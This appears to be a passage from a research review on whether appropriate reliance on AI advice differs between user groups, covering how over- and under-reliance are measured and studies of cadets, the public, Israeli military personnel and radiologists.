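# Does appropriate reliance on AI differ between groups of users, and should evaluations test for it?

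## Appropriate reliance and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems give advice on many decisions that people still make. Software marks a mole as probably cancerous, and a dermatologist decides whether to remove it. A chatbot answers a question about a tax form, and the user decides what to enter. People's reliance on a system is whether they follow or reject its advice. Their reliance is appropriate when they follow the advice where it is right and reject it where it is wrong.

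People can rely on AI inappropriately by following wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, leads to over-reliance. Under-reliance results from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would help.

Users of AI differ in profession, experience, country, language, age and disability. A group of users who share such a trait is a population, and a finding from one population may not hold in another. To test whether it does, researchers need a measure that means the same thing in both populations, but several common measures do not meet this requirement.

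### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and it is the easiest thing to measure. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust, which is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See argued in their review, *Trust in automation* (2004), that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand fully. Researchers usually measure trust with agree-or-disagree statements such as "I think I can trust the AI."

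A trust questionnaire is not enough to measure reliance, because people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between the two and found them quite low on average. Results vary widely between studies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others in which trust and reliance did not match, including one whose researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". A fairly favourable case for questionnaires comes from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice. Even that correlation accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

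In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found that trust and reliance diverged over time. Their 80 participants judged 300 images of coloured squares, each split 51 to 49 between blue and orange, with help from an automated aid. Over the session, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings, collected every ten trials, stayed flat in both groups, but participants became more willing to switch to the aid's answer when its reliability was rising and less willing when it was falling. These changes were modest, and neither slope was significant alone, only the difference between them. Trust questionnaires alone would not have detected that difference.

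Trust scores would have a second problem even if they perfectly predicted how often people follow AI advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to correct their mistakes after right advice, but also more likely to abandon correct answers after wrong advice. So if one population scores higher on trust than another, that alone doesn't show which is better off.

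### The two-answer experiment

Measuring behaviour requires an experiment, and most researchers now use a similar design. For example, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and asked them to sort hotel reviews into genuine ones and fakes written for pay. After two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 more. For each review, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

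The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on exactly half of them. The AI was normally 86% accurate, so 16 ordinary reviews would have contained about two errors, too few to learn how anyone responds to an error. But this selection also meant that participants received much less accurate advice than the real system would have given them.

With right and wrong advice both in good supply, the two failures become rates, each with its own denominator:

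- over-reliance = wrong-advice cases in which the person follows ÷ all wrong-advice cases
- under-reliance = right-advice cases in which the person rejects ÷ all right-advice cases

Someone who follows everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Neither rate means much without the other.

There is a flaw in these simple rates. Suppose a participant takes a fake review for genuine, and the AI makes the same mistake. The participant's final answer matches wrong advice and counts as over-reliance, although the AI changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from what remains:

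- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both ratios run from 0 to 100%, and a perfect user would score 100% on each. Participants who saw plain advice scored 29.59% on the first and 71.87% on the second, which means they rejected most of the useful corrections but mostly kept their right answers. For the other half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. The highlighting raised the first ratio to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and left the second about the same, at 69.45%.

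Not everyone counts this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, nearly all with lay participants, and found three views in use. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which they call the appropriateness view. Two took a dominance view, which concerns how far the technology sways the person, for better or worse. The three label the same eight possible sequences differently:

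| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
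| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted | beneficial reliance |

In the fourth row, a person corrects a mistake by following good advice. This counts as appropriate reliance under the first two views, but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Two papers that report over-reliance in two populations can therefore mean different behaviour by the term.

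Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice has drawbacks. They may anchor on their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this helped lower their figure of 29.59%. The two-answer design also differs from many real tools, which show the advice at once. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used it, because without a first answer researchers can't tell whether the advice corrected someone or they would have reached the same answer without it.

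The ratios are also hard to compare across populations because a person's own skill affects how many chances they get to accept a correction or resist an error. Participants who saw plain advice got 55.5% of their first answers right, so a typical participant had about four chances of each kind in 16 reviews. A more skilled group would have fewer chances to accept corrections and more to resist errors. The cases would differ too, since the mistakes skilled people still make tend to be on the hardest ones. Two groups may therefore see identical materials but have ratios based on different sets of problems.

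### Willingness and discrimination

People may rarely follow an AI's correct advice because they are unwilling to follow the AI at all, or because they are willing but can't tell its good advice from its bad. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice by treating a followed piece of right advice as a hit and a followed piece of wrong advice as a false alarm. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two rates after a transformation called z:

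d′ = z(follow | right) − z(follow | wrong)

Here "follow | right" is the share of right advice that the person follows, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. The same two shares also give the response bias, which measures general willingness to follow advice: c = −½ [z(follow | right) + z(follow | wrong)]. It is negative for people inclined to follow advice and positive for people inclined to reject it.

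Suppose two invented groups work on a task with two possible answers. Group A follows 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while Group B follows 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The groups are almost equally good at telling right advice from wrong, since d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 for A and 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 for B. But A is more willing to follow advice, with a c of −0.77 compared with 0 for B.

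Even if neither group changes its habits, which one does better depends on how often the advice is right. With two options, a person is correct after following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If the advice is right 90% of the time, group A is correct in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85% of cases, and group B in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 70%. If the advice is right 60% of the time, the groups tie at 70%. At 50%, group B leads by 70% to 65%.

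Group A would look worse than group B on a test of over-reliance alone (60% against 30%), but better on a test of under-reliance alone (10% against 30%). If the adviser were 60% accurate, a test of final accuracy would show no difference between them. Planting errors in the advice can therefore bias the comparison. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong will make the cautious group look good, even if the real system is right 90% of the time and caution makes that group miss many correct answers.

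Experiments support the concern about using accuracy to measure appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that used photographs and specifications. When the AI's conclusions from the two sources agreed, participants who were shown both conclusions followed its advice more often, although it was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. These participants became more willing to follow the advice but no better at spotting errors. Final accuracy can't distinguish between these two changes, because either can improve a team's results.

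Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar shift. They asked 290 people in Britain whether a given theme ran through a set of 16 words. Participants who received AI recommendations were about as accurate overall as those who worked alone, but accepted a theme on less evidence. The study counted a hit when someone correctly detected a theme, so its d′ measures performance on the task, not how people used advice. People who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their threshold for accepting a theme was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift.

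That conclusion goes slightly beyond the result. Supporting it would require evidence of how far the recommendations moved the thresholds of more knowledgeable participants compared with everyone else's. The size of that shift could differ between the groups (an interaction effect) even though knowledge was not linked to the average threshold. The participants were also all lay people, so "expert" here means someone who knew more about word puzzles.

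On real tasks, people tend to reject AI advice that contradicts their own judgment. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks including skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes and fake reviews. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to follow either. This reluctance lowered their accuracy. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, but people's final decisions were correct in only about 52%.

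Whether users should follow an AI more often depends on how accurate they are without it. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on a two-option task, and its errors are independent of the user's. A novice who is right 60% of the time will disagree with it in 44% of cases. The AI will be right in 32% of all cases and the novice in 12%, so the novice should usually follow the AI when they disagree. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the AI will be right in 8% of all cases and the expert in 18%, so the expert should usually keep their own answer.

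More skilled people should therefore follow the AI less often when they disagree with it. If novices and experts in this example followed at the same rate, the rates would look fair, but at least one group would be getting fewer answers right than it could. A difference in following rates between junior and senior staff may reflect good judgment, and the lack of a difference may be a warning sign. Berger and colleagues found something like this lack of difference in the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice. Strong and weak performers showed no systematic difference in discrimination or willingness, so the weak performers did not follow more even though they had more to gain from it.

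### What the wrong following rate costs

If the right level of reliance depends on the user and the adviser, researchers need a way to calculate it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, knows from the data how often each source is right in cases of that kind, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

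Their method needs four scores:

- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- R₀ is the better of two blunt policies, always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's.
- B is what the person actually achieved.
- Rᵐ is the best score available to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but may choose the cases.

The gap R − R₀ is the most that combining human and machine could add, and it serves as the unit of account. The total shortfall then splits in two:

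- reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following too much or too little
- discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), the cost of following in the wrong cases

In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 hotel reviews, 50 short and 50 long. The AI is right on 80% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, and the person is right on the rest. An ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on short reviews and gets 40 + 35 = 75 correct. Always following the AI gives 55 and never following it gives 45, so both losses are divided by 75 − 55 = 20. Suppose the person follows the AI 70 times, spread evenly over short and long reviews, and gets 52 correct. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but on all 50 short reviews and only 20 long ones, would get 67. Reliance loss is therefore (75 − 67) ÷ 20 = 0.40, and discrimination loss is (67 − 52) ÷ 20 = 0.75. The person follows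 the AI too often, but loses more by following it on the wrong reviews, and would have done slightly better by always taking the AI's answer.

Guo and colleagues recomputed three published experiments in this way. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss, so advising them to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem. In another, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. The third was a fake-review task in which the AI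 was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the participants' judgments. Such an experiment is a weak test of how well people combine their own judgment with an AI's.

The method is well suited to comparing populations because each group can have its own benchmark, computed from its own first answers, so nobody has to expect surgeons and medical students to follow the AI's advice equally often. It also measures how much differences in behaviour affect the score. Where the person and the AI are about equally good and nothing distinguishes one case from another, any following rate gives about the same score, so two groups can behave very differently without harm to either.

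It also has limits. It requires people to give that first answer, which may anchor them, and it works better for choices between two answers than for estimates on a scale. When every case is a unique text, the ideal decision-maker's score is hard to estimate, and a naive calculation will set it too high. Discrimination loss also doesn't separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself, so a group of beginners and a group of veterans could show the same loss even if one group misjudged the AI and the other misjudged themselves.

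### Why groups might differ at all

The usual starting point is a model of trust. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before they use a particular system. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, age, gender, culture and personality all influence it. Situational trust depends on the task, the surroundings, and how confident the person feels about doing the task unaided. Learned trust comes from experience, and *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into what a person believes about a system before using it and what they learn while using it.

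Each layer gives a reason to expect populations to differ. People from different countries or generations may start with different dispositions. A senior doctor and a junior one may have different confidence in their own reading of the same screen. Users will learn from a system's mistakes if they can check its output, but otherwise they may never discover them.

The model concerns trust, which predicts behaviour poorly, so it is a reason to look for group differences in reliance but not a basis for predicting them. It is also unclear how large the differences should be. Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, found that characteristics of the human correlated with trust at 0.16, against 0.41 for characteristics of the automation. These correlations suggest that trust depends much more on the system than on the user.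 But when the same meta-analysis pooled studies that compared conditions or groups, the standardised effects were nearly equal, at 0.49 for human factors and 0.53 for automation factors.

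## One aircraft-identification test in nine countries and at West Point

Giving groups the same test of behaviour can show whether they differ in reliance, and not only in trust. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries told friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy.

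Both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation have contributed to deaths in aircraft identification. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Operators left the automated settings on as standard practice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew rejected the output of the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

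### How the test works

Participants first learned to classify planes by three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five planes, with a clear view, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more planes. In the five easier rounds, enough of the plane was visible to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

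After each first answer, participants usually saw a recommendation from a supposed team member and could keep or change what they had said. The researchers varied three things at random:

- The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
- The recommendation was either right or wrong.

These make eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

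The advice was right or wrong at random, so the "well tested" advisers and the ones still in testing were both correct about half the time. Participants didn't know this, so it was reasonable to follow the well-tested advisers more often, but doing so could not improve their results.

The nine countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. About 1,000 people took part in each. The samples were representative of all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to compare people who knew more about AI with people who knew less, so they pooled the countries and used nationality as a control variable.

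### The curve

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. Someone who knows nothing about AI will probably be wary of it. Someone who knows a little may overestimate their understanding and miss its limits, as in the Dunning–Kruger effect. With more knowledge, people should learn when to check an algorithm's output.

To test this, they combined three measures into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity (how much a person had heard about AI or studied it) and experience (programming, and using applications the person recognised as AI) each counted for two-fifths. Two quiz questions made up the remaining fifth.

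The outcome was switching, or changing one's first answer after seeing advice. People switched in 23% of all rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, a statistical model that held other characteristics constant predicted switching in 20% of rounds at the lowest level of AI background, a peak of 25% at an intermediate level, and 16% at the highest level. The curve was steepest for familiarity alone, rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

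The fall at the upper end is less certain than it appears from these figures. Very few respondents knew much about AI, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The model's published coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, while three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The coefficients also give the 16% figure only at an index of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 they give about 19%, barely below the 20% at the bottom of the index. The raw averages, without controls, peak much earlier, near the average score of 0.22, so the position of the peak also depends on the analysis.

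A bigger problem with reading the curve as over-reliance is that the switching rate combines switches that corrected a mistake after right advice with switches that gave up a correct answer after wrong advice. The rate also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer, so following it meant not switching. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, these were about half of all the rounds with advice. A drop in switching from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people were better at spotting wrong advice, or just that they were less willing to change their minds.

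Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for the first reading. They calculated how often switching to match the advice corrected a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% at the lowest level of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. However, the measure leaves out everyone who kept their answer, and it also depends on how many first answers were wrong.

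Switching also varied with skill at the task. People who got all five practice planes wrong later switched in more than 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. This difference is desirable, since skilled people have less to gain from advice. The best performers also switched more often when the AI was described as well tested (about 20% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (16%). The worst performers switched about equally often under either description.

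### The public as a stand-in for the military

Horowitz and Kahn wanted to learn about national security decisions but tested ordinary adults, mainly because they saw no reason to assume that the public and the personnel who identify aircraft would differ on the task. They also noted that those personnel are fairly junior rather than senior officials, and that surveying elites in nine countries would have been difficult. They cited earlier research that found the public is often a good proxy for elites when there is no theoretical reason to expect a difference.

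Kahn and colleagues tested that last assumption in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents in the nine-country data from 2022 who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Cadets could plausibly have relied on AI either more or less than other people. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might hand decisions over to machines that are supposed to be accurate. But West Point cadets study AI and military decision-making and know they may one day have to use such systems in combat, which might make them more careful.

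The two groups were close in age but differed in other ways:

| | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Where they were | nine countries | one American academy |
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Men | 43% | 72% |
| Studied science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI index | 0.59 | 0.61 |

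The cadets and the public had nearly identical overall trust scores, but those scores combine quite different opinions. Cadets were more likely to find AI exciting, but they were also more worried about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public tended to agree. A researcher who saw only the overall trust scores would have little reason to expect the groups to behave differently.

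In the easier rounds with AI advice, the rate of switching to a wrong recommendation was 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias, which this report calls over-reliance. The two groups rejected right advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, at almost the same rate (44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public). The researchers concluded that cadets were better protected against wrong advice but no more willing to accept right advice.

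### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues also report a regression in which the predicted rates of following wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice the earlier figures of 3.9% and 9.0% because the regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice. The earlier figures are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. Of 1,592 such rounds in the public sample, about 796 should have had wrong advice, and the 143 errors are 18% of those. The cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 8%. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes, but this hardly changes the result.

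The regression figures are the ones to compare with over-reliance rates from other experiments. They also measure uncertainty better, because the regression accounts for each person contributing several rounds. The simple comparison treats every round as independent and gives a p-value below 0.001, while the regression gives about 0.01. That is still reasonable evidence of a difference, but much of it depends on 20 errors by cadets.

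The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. If about half of the rounds had right advice, the public sample's 718 rejections would be 90% of those rounds, and the cadets' 229 would be 89%. Rates that high would be remarkable. In the pooled experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected right advice in about two-thirds of disagreements.

The likely explanation is how the researchers coded agreement. They defined following advice as switching to match it. Suppose a cadet correctly calls a plane friendly, the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. Because the cadet hasn't switched, the round seems to count as a rejection of correct advice. Rounds with agreement certainly occurred, and the sample screen in the paper's appendix shows the adviser agreeing with the participant. The same rule would record a person who made the same mistake as the AI and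 kept that answer as having correctly rejected wrong advice.

This matters for the comparison because the groups were not equally good at the task. Better participants get more first answers right, so correct advice agrees with them more often, and more of their rounds wrongly count as rejections. For a rough estimate of how large this effect could be, suppose that first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in the practice rounds. Out of 100 rounds with correct advice, the cadets would then have needed correcting in 23 and the public in 48. Both groups switched in about 10 or 11 rounds out of 100, so the cadets would have accepted about half of the corrections they needed, and the public about a fifth.

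| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, out of all rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice, out of rounds with wrong advice (regression) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, out of all rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Did not switch to right advice, out of rounds with right advice (estimate) | 90% | 89% |
| Did not switch to right advice, out of rounds where the first answer was wrong (estimate, using practice accuracy) | 80% | 51% |

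The last row is only an illustration. The same assumption implies that the public followed wrong advice in 35% of disagreements and right advice in only 20%. That is hard to believe, so their first answers were probably more accurate than during practice. If 65% of those answers were right, the public would have rejected about 72% of the corrections they needed. The gap with the cadets would then be smaller, but it would close only if the cadets had lost most of their advantage at the task.

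So the finding that cadets and the public were equally averse to correct advice may well result from the coding. If so, the cadets did better on both counts, and Kahn and colleagues understated their result. Recounting only the rounds in which the first answer and the advice differed would settle this.

### Whether training explains the gap

Training was the explanation that attracted attention, and Defense One put it in the headline of *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). In the article, Horowitz was more careful, saying that the result "suggests" such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues also write that they can't prove training made the difference, though they conclude that it can reduce some biases in how people use AI.

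That is a reasonable guess, but the study was not designed to test it, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets chose a military career, the academy selected them, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Any trait that helps a person get into West Point, or makes them more likely to respond to a survey, could also make them more careful with advice.

Overall, cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice and the public in 23%. Two of the other differences between the samples, sex and practice scores, look too small to explain most of that gap. In the nine-country study, women switched about three percentage points more often than men. The share of women was 29 points higher in the public sample, which would account for about one point of the gap. Practice scores might account for another two. The West Point effect also remains in the regression on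 wrong advice, which controls for sex and practice score.

However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability, and the public's score on them was surprisingly low. The public sample scored 52%, about chance on a task with two possible answers, even though the planes were in plain view, there was no time limit, and participants got feedback after every answer. Some respondents may not have understood the task, and others may have been clicking through an online survey. If so, part of the difference between cadets and the public is a difference in effort. People who pay little attention to the plane also have little basis for rejecting a wrong recommendation, so their inattention would look like over-reliance.

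A difference in attention might also explain a finding that Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of good calibration. In their comparison of the types of advice, which uses lower switching rates than those above, cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public barely reacted to the description, switching in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds. Cadets may have learned to consider how well a system has been tested before relying on it, or they may have read the description more carefully than the public did.

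The three years between the surveys are harder to dismiss. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025, when many had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded certain. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because identifying a plane requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knew little about AI. But people had more experience of AI advice by 2025, which could change how they used it even on a task that requires no technical knowledge. The researchers accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores reflect the spread of AI tools since the first survey. Students at an ordinary American university might have done just as well in 2025, but it is impossible to tell because the study had no such group to compare with the cadets.

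Nationality is a similar problem. If each country contributed equally to the public sample, only about 78 of the 702 participants were American. The study therefore compares American cadets with young people who mostly live elsewhere, so what looks like a difference between soldiers and civilians could be a difference between countries.

There is also some evidence against the most obvious version of the training explanation, that cadets make fewer errors because they know more about AI. In the regression, a higher AI background did not predict fewer errors, and the West Point effect remained after the researchers controlled for it. This isn't decisive, because the regression assumed a straight-line relationship between AI background and errors, which could miss a curve that rises and then falls. But the curve also lends this explanation little support. Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets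 are further along it, towards the well-calibrated end. However, the cadets' average score is 0.41, or about 0.39 with the index's original weights, which is close to the peak in the nine-country model, where people switch most. Only the raw averages, which peak earlier, put the cadets on the falling side.

General training in making decisions could still be responsible, since the index doesn't measure it. A direct test would compare cadets before and after a course, or give the course to a random half of them.

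A researcher who used the 702 young civilians to predict how these cadets would handle wrong advice would have predicted about twice as many errors as the cadets made. The civilians were therefore a poor stand-in for the cadets on this measure, whether the difference came from training, selection, nationality or the passage of three years. The cadets are themselves a proxy for the military, since they are students who have not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues note that sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the military might behave differently from the cadets.

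### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

A much larger study of military personnel found a reluctance to rely on AI that the cadets had not shown. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports on a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use to choose targets. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

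In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) describes the study he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

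The two studies use "automation bias" to mean different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether soldiers rely too much on AI. At West Point it meant following AI advice that was wrong. The Israeli study mainly compared AI advice with human advice, to see whether people deferred more to the AI. According to the project page for the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the team wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human assessments because they worried about AI's limits and about who would be accountable.

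Like the Israeli participants, the cadets received both AI and human advice. The Israelis preferred the human advice, but the cadets treated the two sources alike, switching in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, a difference well within chance.

Differences between the tasks could easily explain this. The cadets had to call a plane friendly or hostile, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against features they could see. Their mistakes had no consequences, since they earned course credit for finishing the survey, however accurate they were. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve an attack that might kill civilians, based on intelligence someone else had gathered. They could also decline to strike, and a person who feels responsible for the deaths may prefer to decline when a machine has chosen the target. This explanation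 fits the finding that the aversion was strongest when collateral damage was high. It also fits the effect of the extra information, which gave people more to judge the recommendation by.

An approval rate is also a weaker measure of appropriate reliance than an error rate. A plane in the aircraft test is either friendly or hostile, so the researchers know which advice people should have followed. But whether someone should approve a strike depends partly on how much harm to civilians they think a target justifies. Approving fewer of the strikes an AI recommends is under-reliance only if those strikes deserved approval. The Israeli results also cannot show whether soldiers differ from civilians, because every participant was in the military.

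## Clinicians given wrong AI advice, by experience

Cadets and civilians differ in many ways besides training. Clinicians at different stages of the same career are easier to compare because they do similar work and can judge the same images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with little, moderate or long experience.

### Mammograms with planted errors

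Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

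| Experience | Radiologists | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, but when it was wrong the very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. That 26-point gap is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people, because the spread of individual scores implies a standard error of about 6 points. The moderately experienced readers were only 5 points ahead of the inexperienced, which could easily be chance. However, inexperienced readers were more likely than either other group to follow advice that put a mammogram in too high a category.

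Even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong AI advice. Dratsch told RSNA that he found this surprising.

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without advice. A radiologist who would have made the same mistake alone counts as misled, a flaw that Schemmer and colleagues' two-answer design removes. Inexperienced readers presumably make more mistakes alone, so some of the gap may be a difference in skill. The 12 mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder than the other 28. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

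A more recent experiment, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), controlled for case difficulty. It used written descriptions of 15 breast imaging cases, not the images themselves. Each case had two versions with the same findings, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. Each of the 20 trainee radiologists saw only one version of each case.

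Ten of the trainees were in their first three years. They recommended the correct next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's advice was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The other ten, who were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. They also seem to have recognised the bad estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early trainees. This is direct evidence that the more experienced trainees were better at telling right advice from wrong, but each group had only ten people, and again there was no measure of how they would have done without the AI.

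### Comparisons with unaided readings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included that measure. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan once alone and once with commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm in half of the scans.

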